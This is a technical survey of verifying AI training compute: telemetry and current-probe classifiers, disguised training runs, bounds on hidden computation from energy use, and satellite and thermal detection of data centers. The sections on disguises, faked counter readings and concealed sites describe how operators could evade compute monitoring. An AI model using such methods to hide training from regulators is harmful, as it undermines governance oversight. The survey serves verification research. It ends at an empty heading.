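$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The average score over six programs was 98% when each program always ran with the same settings, and 85% for versions that used a different method of parallel computing and a varying number of processes. Accuracy improved when the researchers gave each setting its own label, so the same program with new settings can look like a different program.

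Both classifiers could recognize only programs they had been trained on. Copos and Peisert thought this tolerable because 10 to 50 applications make up most of the work at many scientific centers. *Power Profile Monitoring and Tracking Evolution of System-Wide HPC Workloads*, a study at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, grouped more than 60,000 jobs from a year on the Summit supercomputer, and its classifier could also label a job "unknown" if it fit none of the groups. A verifier would need such a class too, but could only ask the operator about the jobs in it.

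A cloud provider can learn something about a customer's computation without any sensor, because its billing records show what hardware the customer rented and for how long. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that providers begin with these records. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network was much more likely than others to be planning a large training run.

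Billing records also give an upper bound on how much computation a customer could have done. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, 100 H100s rented for 30 days can perform at most about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ operations, so the customer can't have completed a training run of $10^{24}$ operations on them. A customer with 1,000 H100s could have, but could also have spent the month serving a chatbot. Customers can hardly falsify these records, because the provider creates them, but they can split a job between several providers. Many of the largest AI developers also own their data centers or have close ties to a cloud company, so no independent party keeps their records.

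Heim and colleagues suggested training classifiers on power, network and chip-utilization data, which many providers already collect. Earlier researchers had reached 95% accuracy with such data from a cluster at MIT. But Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Customers might also disguise their work, a problem that *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as unsolved.

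### Nine counters, read once a second

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) addresses that challenge with telemetry that every recent Nvidia GPU provides. It uses nine counters: how busy the processor and the memory are, how much memory is in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates at which data enters and leaves the chip. Reading them once a second doesn't noticeably slow the chip, whereas a more detailed profiling tool that other researchers had used increased a job's running time by 1,200 to 5,300%.

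The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, in single machines with up to eight GPUs. Of these, 867 were training runs, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference runs, and the remaining 185 included physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips.

The classifier divides each run into 30-second windows and computes 166 features for each. Most of these (117) come from calculating 13 basic statistics, such as the mean and the spread, for each of the nine counters. Others measure how closely a reading resembles those from 1 to 20 seconds earlier, how fast memory use grows and when it levels off, and how often the chip switches between busy and idle. A random forest of 400 decision trees then classifies the window. Each tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features and casts a vote.

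One forest separates AI work from everything else, and another separates training from inference. The second uses how the readings change over time rather than absolute levels such as average power, which can mislead. For example, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 35% of them had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic in the range typical of training.

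Across undisguised and disguised runs together, the classifier labeled 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of non-training ones. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference. On undisguised work alone, a classifier trained on data from all nine GPUs made no errors on new runs. The false alarms may therefore result partly from preparing the classifier for disguises, because a classifier that learns to detect training that resembles inference will also mislabel some inference as training.

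### False alarms across a large site

A classifier with a false-alarm rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 306 of 10,000 chips that were not training in a single 30-second window. More than half of the windows in the study came from training runs, which is why 97% of the flags were correct. If only 1 chip in 100 were training, about 25% of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

The number of flags is less of a problem when the verifier is looking for one large run. If 1,000 chips work on the same job and the classifier's errors are independent, a non-training job would have about 31 flagged chips, give or take 5, and a training job about 989, so the two would be easy to tell apart. But errors on chips doing the same work probably aren't independent. If the classifier mistakes a certain kind of inference for training, it will tend to make that mistake on all 1,000 chips, and counting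 flags won't help.

The false-alarm rate therefore depends on which innocent jobs a site runs. Rahman and Tajdari say they did not test some kinds of work that are common in real data centers, including multi-user inference serving and data processing, so the rate at a real site could be well above or below 3.06%. They also note that a verifier can adjust the threshold. A regulator searching for secret training might accept more false alarms, while a cloud provider wary of accusing its customers might accept more misses.

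### Ten million readings a second

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one signal from outside the chip, but sampled it much faster. They clamped a Rogowski probe, a coil that responds to changes in current, around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. The probe doesn't register steady current, so it can't measure how much energy the chip uses.

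They made 930 recordings of ordinary work: 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training, plus 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including idling. Like the telemetry study, they used one forest to identify AI work and another to separate training from inference. Their 30 features don't depend on the size of the signal. Twenty-two describe how its energy is spread over frequencies, and eight describe its rhythm, such as how often the chip goes from active to quiet. The classifier sorted recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for language models that were not among its examples. Always guessing "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

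Training stood out mainly because of the optimizer update, which changes the weights and has no counterpart in inference. Most of the models in the experiment processed eight passages of 512 tokens per training step, or 4,096 tokens. The forward pass takes about two operations per weight for each token and the backward pass about four, so a step performs roughly 25,000 operations per weight before the update. The update takes perhaps a dozen operations per weight, but the chip still has to fetch every weight and its gradient from memory and write the new weight back, so its arithmetic circuits are mostly idle. Power drops during the update, and the remaining variation is concentrated at low frequencies.

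A slow sensor could easily miss the drop. If power falls by two thirds for 50 milliseconds, the average over a full second falls by only about 3%. This may partly explain why Kimpson and colleagues saw the power of a single A100 vary by just a few watts during each iteration. It also helps explain why the telemetry classifier needs so many signals. With one reading a second, it has to rely on slower patterns, such as how memory fills up.

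Ten million readings a second was far more than necessary. Accuracy was still around 95% at about 38,000 a second, slightly fewer than an ordinary audio recording uses. Almost all of the signal's energy lies below 20,000 Hz, and the steps of training differ most below 200 Hz. A cheaper, slower instrument might therefore do nearly as well.

The test was easier than real monitoring in that its inference workloads only processed prompts and never generated answers. Generating text, like an optimizer update, leaves the arithmetic circuits waiting for memory, so its power draw might resemble that of an update more than the power draw of prompt processing does. Until someone records a working chatbot with such a probe, the 97% result is weak evidence of how often this classifier would mistake a chatbot's work for training.

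Large training runs might look different too. Every training recording in the study contained at least one complete update, but some production runs take tens of seconds per update, so a five-second recording could fall between updates. Chips in large runs also often divide the weights among themselves, so each updates only a small share and the drop in power should be shorter. The pauses for synchronization might then be easier to recognize than the drop, but a chip working alone doesn't have any.

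### Unfamiliar hardware

Data centers replace their chips every few years, and a verifier can't collect new examples on every model, so a classifier has to work on chip models it wasn't trained on. Rahman and Tajdari tested this by training their classifier on eight of the nine GPU models and applying it to the ninth. Accuracy was at least 99.4% each time.

Many of the programs in that test had probably also run on the other eight models, so the test shows that a classifier can recognize a familiar program on an unfamiliar chip, which is easier than recognizing an unfamiliar program on an unfamiliar chip. Variety in the training examples also matters greatly. A classifier trained on a single data center GPU was still more than 90% accurate on other data center models, but one trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on them.

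All nine chip models came from Nvidia. No one has tried the method on AMD or Huawei chips or on the accelerators that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which have different counters. The evidence for the probe is even more limited, since Gargiulo and Kulp used one H200, and another H200 might produce a slightly different signal. Every large training run uses several servers, but neither study covered a job that ran on more than one.

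### Disguised training

Both studies also tested their classifiers on training that the researchers had disguised as permitted work, in 20 ways in the telemetry study and four in the probe study. How much of this training a classifier detected depended mainly on whether it had learned from similar examples.

| Examples the classifier had learned from | Detected from telemetry | Detected with the probe |
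|---|---|---|
| Honest work only | 0 to 100% | 30 to 100% |
| Honest work and other disguises | 43 to 100% | 48 to 100% |
| Honest work and the same disguise | 100% | 86 to 100%, on unfamiliar language models |

The middle row is the most useful to a verifier, which can prepare for known disguises but not for one an operator has just invented. There, the telemetry classifier detected at least 90% of windows for 15 of the 20 kinds of disguise. The hardest kind, for which it detected 43% of windows, came from researchers who knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The classifier did best on training spread over several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% of windows. This is encouraging because the runs that treaties would restrict need many chips.

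The middle row may still be too optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari worked in five rounds, designing new disguises against the current classifier and then retraining it. A real operator could introduce a new disguise before the verifier retrains. At that stage, detection was much lower, between 48 and 57% for the third round's disguises and as low as 6% for one in the last round, whose designers had studied the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the contest favors the verifier. That seems plausible if the verifier keeps its classifier secret and retrains it often, but they did not establish whether repeated retraining would eventually stop an operator who can study each new version.

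In the probe study, the classifier caught at least 99% of three kinds of disguised training that it had not learned from. It caught 48 to 88% of the fourth. Gargiulo and Kulp then added a rule that searches each recording for a single optimizer update. It compares the quietest 20 milliseconds with the typical strength of the signal:

$$\text{dip} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest 20-millisecond average}}{\text{median}}$$

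A steady signal gives a value near 0, and an optimizer update gives a much larger one. If the dip is deep enough and mostly low-frequency, the rule changes the label from inference to training. An idle chip also produces a dip, but with a different mix of frequencies. With the rule, detection of the fourth kind rose to at least 98%.

Gargiulo and Kulp set the threshold so that the rule caused no false alarms on their ordinary recordings. When they set the threshold on some of those recordings and tested the rule on the rest, it added 0.6 percentage points to the false-alarm rate in one version of the classifier and 2.5 in another. The larger increase would mean 250 more false alarms per 10,000 chips doing ordinary work. They also designed the rule after seeing the disguise that had beaten the classifier, so the 98% doesn't show how well the rule would work against a different disguise.

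The probe study suggests that the probe makes disguise considerably harder than telemetry does, since its detection rates were 48 to 88% even without the rule, compared with 43% with telemetry. The comparison is weak because the researchers who designed the hardest disguise in the telemetry study knew the classifier's inner workings.

The disguises cut training speed by 28 to 69% on the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp report slowdowns. A run that would normally take three months would take between four and ten. The classifier always detected the disguise that produced the smallest slowdown, 28%. The hardest disguise to detect slowed training by 34 to 69% and restricted which weights the operator could change. Rahman and Tajdari expect such slowdowns to make disguise uneconomic for the largest runs. As with facility meters, a government with spare chips might accept them.

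### Who controls the readings

These detection rates don't matter if the operator can fake the readings. Telemetry is acceptable evidence when a cloud provider monitors a tenant, because the provider runs the software that reports it and the tenant usually can't change that software. The exception is a tenant who rents a whole machine and installs all of its software, and readings from such a machine are harder for the provider to collect.

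An operator under suspicion controls both the chips and the reporting software. It could train a model while sending the verifier counter readings recorded during last week's inference, and a better classifier would not reveal this. The telemetry study's results therefore assume that special hardware protects the counters and signs their readings. Providing that hardware is a separate problem. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores signals that might be harder to fake.

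A current probe belongs to the verifier, and an operator can change its readings only by changing what the chip does. But Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the regulator would need physical access, tamper protection and probably a continuous presence on site. Rahman has proposed a follow-up that would test probes, microphones, thermal cameras and magnetic sensors. The budget on Manifund, a funding site, lists a Rogowski coil at $150. At that price, coils for 10,000 chips would cost $1.5 million, not counting recording equipment or installation.

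A probe can also reveal too much. Other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even text that users had typed, so operators will object to a probe that might do the same. A slower probe may reveal less, and the results at 38,000 readings a second suggest it could still classify the work.

A verifier could combine the two methods by reading telemetry from every chip and checking a random sample with probes. If an operator falsified the readings of 1,000 chips out of 10,000, the chance that 50 randomly placed probes would all miss them is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%. This only works if the operator can't move the hidden job away from the probed chips, so inspectors would have to choose the chips at short notice and install the probes quickly. The probes would also have to expose false telemetry, and Rahman and Tajdari provide some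 evidence that this is possible. On a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug, the GPU's reported power closely tracked changes in power at the wall during honest work. Some disguised runs drew 180 to 230 watts outside the GPU, compared with 68 to 80 watts for honest AI and scientific work, and none of the GPU's counters showed the difference.

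## Why energy use does not fix the amount of computation

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100s one chip at a time and found that total energy only weakly limits the possible amount of computation. The energy per operation varies widely, and the operator controls most of what it depends on. This makes it hard for a verifier to estimate the size of a training run by dividing the site's energy use by the energy per operation, even after a detector like that of Kimpson and colleagues has used the same meter to show that the site is training. Baker and colleagues listed the precision of such estimates among their example questions for hardware specialists.

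### What one operation costs

A chip computes by switching transistors, and each switch charges or discharges a little wiring. Its power draw is roughly

$$P = \varepsilon F + P_0$$

where $F$ is the number of operations per second, $\varepsilon$ is the energy each operation adds, and $P_0$ is the overhead, meaning the power that leakage, cooling and idle circuits draw anyway. The energy per operation is

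$$\varepsilon = \frac{\alpha K V^2}{N}$$

Here $K$ is the capacitance of the circuitry, $\alpha$ the share of it that switches in one clock cycle, $V$ the supply voltage, and $N$ the number of operations per cycle. The clock speed cancels out because a faster clock raises power and operations per second by the same factor. It still matters because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage.

Number format has the largest effect on energy per operation. AI chips can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and arithmetic on shorter numbers switches less circuitry. Kimpson and colleagues multiplied matrices in five formats, with six kinds of input values and two memory arrangements. With the input values and memory arrangement fixed, the format that used the most energy per operation typically used 13.5 times as much as the one that used the least. Software can sometimes change the format without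 changing the task. On Nvidia's newer GB200, a 32-bit matrix product was about 40% more energy-efficient when the chip assembled it from 16-bit products, according to *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026).

The input values changed the energy by a factor of 1.88. A circuit uses more energy when its inputs keep changing because it switches more often, whereas it hardly switches when multiplying zeros by zeros. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, had already found that the energy depends less on the values than on how much they differ from one row or column to the next. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) summarizes one of their tests, in which an A100 drew 67% more power on random values than on constant ones and ran about 4% slower, so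 the same multiplication took about 74% more energy.

Where the chip kept its data made a difference of only 4%. Fetching a number from external memory takes about a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from memory on the chip, but a large matrix multiplication reuses each number many times. The difference would be much larger for a program that does less arithmetic per fetch. Even in matrix multiplication, the energy used to move data isn't negligible on newer chips. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving data took 17.9% of the energy of one large multiplication on an Nvidia B200, and that reorganizing the work cut this share to 12.6%.

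Kimpson and colleagues had to estimate the effect of voltage because their computing center did not let them set the clock. They assumed that voltage can vary by about 10% in either direction, which changes the energy by a factor of $(1.1/0.9)^2$, or about 1.5. Operators can usually set the clock. AMD and Nvidia let users choose its frequency, as *Reducing Compute Waste in LLMs through Kernel-Level DVFS* (2026) explains, and the voltage changes with it. The most efficient setting also depends on the job. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an H100 did the most work per joule at a power limit of 300 watts for language-model inference and 400 watts for language-model training.

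Across all 60 combinations, the energy per operation ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. One joule could therefore power between 51 billion and 1.3 trillion operations.

Estimates of computation from energy use would have errors even if the operator were honest. Liu and colleagues predicted the energy use of various programs on a B200 by assuming a fixed energy per operation, and their predictions were off by 5.89% on average and 25% at worst. Their own model reduced the average error to 0.69%, but it requires counts of events inside the chip. A power meter can't measure those, and a verifier who gets them from the operator's chips has to trust the operator again.

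### An upper limit on undeclared work

A verifier usually has a declaration of the work to compare with the meter reading. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much extra computation a data center could run while its energy reading still looked consistent with the declared work. They assumed that the meter is perfect and that the verifier has confirmed by other means, such as re-execution, that the declared work ran in the declared format.

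Suppose a chip performs $D$ declared operations and $U$ undeclared ones during a window of $T$ seconds. The energy it uses is

$$E = \varepsilon_D D + \varepsilon_U U + E_0$$

where $\varepsilon_D$ and $\varepsilon_U$ are the average energies per declared and undeclared operation, and $E_0$ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows only that $\varepsilon_D$ lies between a low value $\varepsilon_{lo}$ and a high value $\varepsilon_{hi}$, and that the overhead power lies somewhere in a range of width $\Delta P_0$. It can't object to a reading that an honest operator might have produced, so it raises an alarm only if $E$ exceeds the energy of declared work at its most expensive plus the highest overhead.

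Undeclared work can use the most energy when the declared work and the overhead actually use as little as possible. The unused allowance is then $(\varepsilon_{hi}-\varepsilon_{lo})D + \Delta P_0 T$. Dividing it by the lowest possible $\varepsilon_U$ gives the largest number of undeclared operations consistent with the energy reading.

It helps to express this as a share of what the chip could do. Let $F_{max}$ be its peak rate in the declared format, so that its capacity over the window is $F_{max}T$, and let $h = D/(F_{max}T)$ be the share of that capacity taken up by declared work. The energy limit is then

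$$\frac{U}{F_{max}T} \le sh + b, \qquad s = \frac{\varepsilon_{hi}-\varepsilon_{lo}}{\varepsilon_U}, \qquad b = \frac{\Delta P_0}{\varepsilon_U F_{max}}$$

The slope $s$ reflects uncertainty about how much energy declared work uses, and $b$ reflects uncertainty about the overhead. This limit rises with $h$ because more hidden energy use can go undetected when there is more declared work.

Undeclared work also needs time on the chip. The declared work takes up at least a share $h$ of the window, which leaves at most $1-h$. If the undeclared work uses a format with a peak rate $\gamma$ times that of the declared format, it can amount to at most $(1-h)\gamma$. Undeclared work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound is the smaller one:

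$$\beta(h) = \min\left[\,sh + b,\; (1-h)\gamma\,\right]$$

The first limit rises with $h$ and the second falls, so the worst case is where they cross:

$$h^* = \frac{\gamma - b}{s+\gamma}, \qquad \beta^* = \gamma\,\frac{s+b}{s+\gamma}$$

### The A100 case

In the published example, the operator declares work in a 16-bit format, and the undeclared work uses 8-bit integers. The declared work uses between 1.10 and 2.19 pJ per operation, depending mostly on the input values. An A100's published peak rates are 312 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit format and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so $\gamma = 2$. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 2)* (2026) gives the B200's corresponding peaks as 2.25 and 4.5 quadrillion, which is the same ratio.

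To find the overhead range, Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 in five states, from a cold chip to one that had just finished heavy work. Its power draw varied from 62.9 to 96.2 watts. Allowing for a 5% meter error at each end widens the gap between these figures to 41.2 watts.

Measuring the energy used by undeclared work required a separate experiment. In each ten-second window, the chip did a fixed amount of declared work, then a varying number of additional operations, and then idled. The slope of total energy against the number of additional operations gave the energy per additional operation, which was at least 0.51 pJ for 8-bit integers. Dividing a program's total energy by its number of operations would have given a higher figure, because that total includes energy that the chip would use even when idle.

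With these values,

$$s = \frac{2.19-1.10}{0.51} \approx 2.14, \qquad b = \frac{41.2}{0.51 \times 312} \approx 0.26$$

The picojoules and trillions cancel in $b$. In the worst case, declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity ($h^* \approx 0.42$), and the verifier can't rule out undeclared operations equal to 116% of that capacity ($\beta^* \approx 1.16$). The total can exceed 100% because 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit ones that define the capacity.

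The same result can be stated in watts. At 42% use, the chip averages about 131 trillion declared operations a second, which could draw anywhere from 144.4 to 287.5 watts. The difference of 143.1 watts, plus 41.2 watts for the overhead, leaves 184.3 watts unexplained. At 0.51 pJ per operation, that is enough for 361 trillion undeclared operations a second, almost three times the declared number. These would just fit into the remaining 58% of the chip's time.

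| Declared use of the chip | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.80 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 2.18 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The table shows that a power meter is useful when declared use is low. If the operator claims that a chip is idle, the meter lowers the limit on hidden computation from 2.00 to 0.26. Above 42% declared use, the energy limit is the looser of the two, so a verifier who knows the number of chips and has confirmed the declared work learns nothing more about the amount of hidden computation from total energy.

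### How much a real chip could hide

The figure of 1.16 may overstate what is possible on an A100. It assumes that declared work, undeclared work and overhead all use the least energy they can in the same window, which no one has shown can happen on a single chip. It is also based on published peak rates. In the researchers' tests, the chip reached 247 trillion 16-bit operations a second and 308 trillion 8-bit ones, so $\gamma$ was only 1.25. Using those rates would lower the worst case to 0.91.

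Kimpson and colleagues also tested how much computation a chip can hide in practice. They ran the same declared work twice on an A100, each time in a ten-second window. The second run included undeclared operations as well, but its total energy was close enough to the first run's to pass the verifier's test. The largest undeclared amount that passed was 0.41 of the chip's capacity, with declared use at 21.6%, where the formula allows 0.72. For a verifier who has only total energy and the confirmed declaration, the true worst case on this chip should therefore lie between 0.41 and 1.16.

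A better analysis of total energy could not lower the 0.41, because the chip actually did the work. But the 0.41 is not evidence that an operator could hide a useful training run of that size. The undeclared operations used 0.54 pJ each, about as much as the multiplications of zeros that Kimpson and colleagues used to find the minimum energy per operation, and multiplying zeros computes nothing. When they ran part of a real language model in 8-bit integers, each operation took at least 2.53 pJ. At 2.53 pJ per operation, the same energy would have been enough to use only about 0.09 of the chip's capacity.

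The worst case of 1.16 could be too low because of other gaps in the measurements. The clock stayed within 3% of one speed during the tests of declared work, while a real operator could vary it much more. If the assumed voltage factor of 1.5 raised the upper end of the declared range from 2.19 to about 3.3 pJ, the worst case would be about 1.45. The energy readings also came from a sensor inside the chip. A meter on the power cable would also measure conversion losses and cooling, which would make the overhead less certain.

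### Information that narrows the limit

More information about the work or the chip can greatly lower the worst case. Each row of this table adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Total energy, and that the declared work ran in its declared format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed and with the same data movement | 0.34 |
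| Undeclared work costs at least as much as the language-model work that the researchers measured | 0.071 |
| The chip was loaded and working throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The second row requires that the verifier observe the operator's clock. The chip could report it, the site could fix it by policy, or an antenna might pick it up from the chip's emissions, but Kimpson and colleagues say that no one can deploy any of these methods yet. If the verifier can't observe the clock, re-execution lowers the worst case only to about 1. The worst case of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's hardware matches the operator's to within 0.05 pJ per operation. Key energies per operation on three other A100s agreed to within 2 or 3%. With a mismatch of 0.2 pJ, which might be more typical of chips from different makers, the worst case rises to about 0.54.

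The third row adds an assumption about the cheater and needs no new instrument. Alone, it would lower the worst case from 1.16 to about 0.40, nearly as much as re-execution does. Excluding multiplications of zeros is reasonable, but 2.53 pJ may be too high a minimum for useful work. That figure comes from one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, processing text without training. In the same study, plain 16-bit matrix multiplication on random values, the kind of arithmetic that makes up most of training, used at most 2.19 pJ, even with idle power included. An efficient training program might therefore fall below the assumed minimum, and the 0.071 and 0.059 in the table would then be too low.

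Kimpson and colleagues also considered a cheater who uses only 16-bit numbers, because they doubt that anyone could train a frontier model in 8-bit integers. This restriction lowers the first figure to 0.66 and the second to 0.23. The assumption suits the A100 better than newer chips such as the B200, which offer an 8-bit floating-point format at twice the 16-bit speed.

At the bottom of the table, about 70% of the remaining uncertainty comes from the overhead. A trusted measurement of the overhead would lower the worst case from 0.059 to 0.030. A verifier who had already met the other conditions would therefore gain more from measuring idle power than from learning more about the declared work.

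### Consequences for thresholds

A legal threshold is a fixed number of operations, but the amount of computation that could go unnoticed grows with the number of chips and the length of the run. Kimpson and colleagues don't give a formula for a whole site, but multiplying their single-chip results gives a rough estimate. A site with 10,000 A100s has a capacity of about $2.7 \times 10^{23}$ 16-bit operations a day. The 2025 draft treaty would begin to require approval at $10^{22}$ operations and would ban training above $10^{24}$. At a worst case of 1.16 times the site's capacity, undeclared work could reach the ban threshold in a little over three days. At 0.41 times capacity it would take nine days, and at 0.059 about nine weeks. Even at 0.059, undeclared work could pass the approval threshold within about 15 hours.

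Without a declaration, the meter reading is even harder to interpret. At the A100's rates of energy use per operation, $10^{24}$ operations could take about 220 to 5,400 megawatt-hours, or 310 to 610 if the verifier knows they were 16-bit. A site that used 400 megawatt-hours on 16-bit work might be above or below the limit.

Rules also have to say which operations count. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator who declares $10^{25}$ operations for a run in which the chips perform $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. The power used depends on the larger number, so a verifier who compared a power-based estimate with the declaration could mistake ordinary recomputation for a hidden run. Number formats matter too. The reporting rule in US Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, counted integer and floating-point operations alike, although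 the energy they take on an A100 can differ by more than a factor of ten.

Energy readings are more useful for ruling out large hidden computations at small sites. If the worst case really is 0.059, a site with fewer than about 1,700 A100s could not hide $10^{24}$ operations within a year. If it is 1.16, that is true only of sites with fewer than about 90.

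## What cooling and satellite images show

A verifier with no meter at a site can estimate its power use from heat, because nearly all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat that the operator has to remove from the building. The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the site could use, and the heat the site gives off indicates how much it uses on average. These estimates are a less reliable guide to the amount of computation than metered energy use, which is itself only a loose guide.

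### Estimating capacity from above

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognize a large data center. Its big, flat-roofed halls resemble warehouses, but it has a substation, long rows of backup diesel generators, and cooling equipment with fans, while a warehouse has only trucks and loading areas around its edges. Most of these features are visible in images with 50-centimeter pixels, but seeing the small fans on an air-cooled chiller requires pixels of 30 centimeters or less.

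Cooling equipment also explains why small sites are hard to find. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers, which would be unusual on a building of its size. It fits into about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100s would more often use air-cooled chillers, which are harder to tell from ordinary building equipment. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no noticeable cooling outside.

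The research institute Epoch AI uses such images to estimate power for its public database of AI data centers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its size and its fans. If a site has $n$ units that each remove $q$ watts, then

$$P_{\text{IT}} = \frac{n\,q}{k}, \qquad P_{\text{site}} = P_{\text{IT}} \times \text{peak PUE}$$

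Here $P_{\text{IT}}$ is the power capacity of the computing equipment, and $k$ allows for heat from other sources, such as power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the whole site's power capacity divided by $P_{\text{IT}}$. Epoch AI normally assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else.

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From these the model calculates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts, so the permit implies

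$$\frac{144{,}480}{3} \times 4{,}396 \text{ W} \approx 211.7 \text{ MW}$$

The two figures differ by less than 1%, but most estimates are less accurate. Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be anywhere between half and twice the model's figure. Where Epoch AI had another estimate to compare with, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of it. But Epoch AI had tuned the model on those same comparisons, so they are a weak test of how accurate it would be at a new site. Epoch AI's further analysis suggests that 80% of estimates of computing power, in megawatts, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the estimate is 100 megawatts, the true figure would then usually be between 71 and 140.

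Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard halls, which have no obvious fans outside, although one can house tens of thousands of chips. Independent evidence helps. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates from sources such as company reports, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

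Estimating the number of chips takes another step. Researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number or type of chips inside. Epoch AI usually infers the type from which chips the owner had been buying. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole Omaha site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s. At $10^{15}$ operations per second each, they would reach the draft treaty's limit of $10^{24}$ operations in 84 minutes. If the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, they would still take only one to two hours, so even a rough estimate is enough to show that the site could break the limit.

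### Heat seen from orbit

Cooling equipment looks much the same in an ordinary photograph whether the halls behind it are full or empty. Thermal infrared images might show the difference. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) called them "particularly promising" for finding concealed data centers. Scher and Thiergart suggested that a working data center might stand out because it stays at nearly the same temperature all day.

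Later evidence is less encouraging, partly because public thermal sensors have coarse resolution. NASA's *Introduction to Thermal Remote Sensing and Applications in Urban Heat Island Mapping* (2026) gives a resolution of 60 to 100 meters for existing instruments and about 50 to 60 meters for the next generation, which will revisit a place every one to three days.

Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026), in *The data heat island effect*, used satellite data on a 500-meter grid to study thousands of data centers outside dense cities, and found that the land surface was about 2°C warmer on average after a site opened. That would be a strong signal if the heat came from the servers, but Judge (2026), in *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, argues that concrete roofs and parking lots alone could explain the warming. The science writer Andy Masley estimated the contribution from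 waste heat. Spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometers, the heat from a 100-megawatt site comes to 12.5 watts per square meter. He assumes that 2 to 5% of it reaches the ground, which would warm the surface by 0.02 to 0.05°C, far below the 1.5°C or so that Marinoni and colleagues reported at that distance. Masley could not explain why the temperature jumped around the opening date, but waste heat doesn't explain a sudden jump well either, because data centers usually fill up over months.

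Journalists at Amenaza Roboto tried to separate the warming caused by servers from the warming caused by lost vegetation at a 12-megawatt data center in Pando, Uruguay, in an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. They compared 25 years of Landsat satellite images of the site with images of two nearby industrial buildings that had no industrial cooling. The site had become 2.1°C warmer than its surroundings. They attributed about 0.2°C to a background trend, most of the rest to the loss of vegetation, and only 0.32°C to the servers and their cooling. Isolating that 0.32°C took more than 32,000 temperature readings, and the figure is an average over years of operation, so the method can't track a site's load from week to week. The journalists went inside and confirmed that one of the four server rooms was empty.

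Commercial satellites can capture more detail. SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images, released one with a resolution of 3.5 meters and said it showed which parts of a large data center in Rockdale, Texas, were active (SatVu, 2025). The company advertised near-real-time monitoring, but its satellite most likely took the picture in 2023, according to Space.com's *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center*. The site belongs to a bitcoin mining company. The warm chillers and transformers in the image are evidence that machines were running, but AI chips would heat the same equipment in the same way.

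An operator can also release heat where satellites are unlikely to detect it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, 2026) estimate that a 200-megawatt cluster on the seabed would warm the sea surface by less than 0.3°C if the current were faster than 0.17 meters a second, as it usually is near coasts. But they expect an operator violating a treaty to prefer an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building to the seabed, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs.

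### How cooling hides the training cycle

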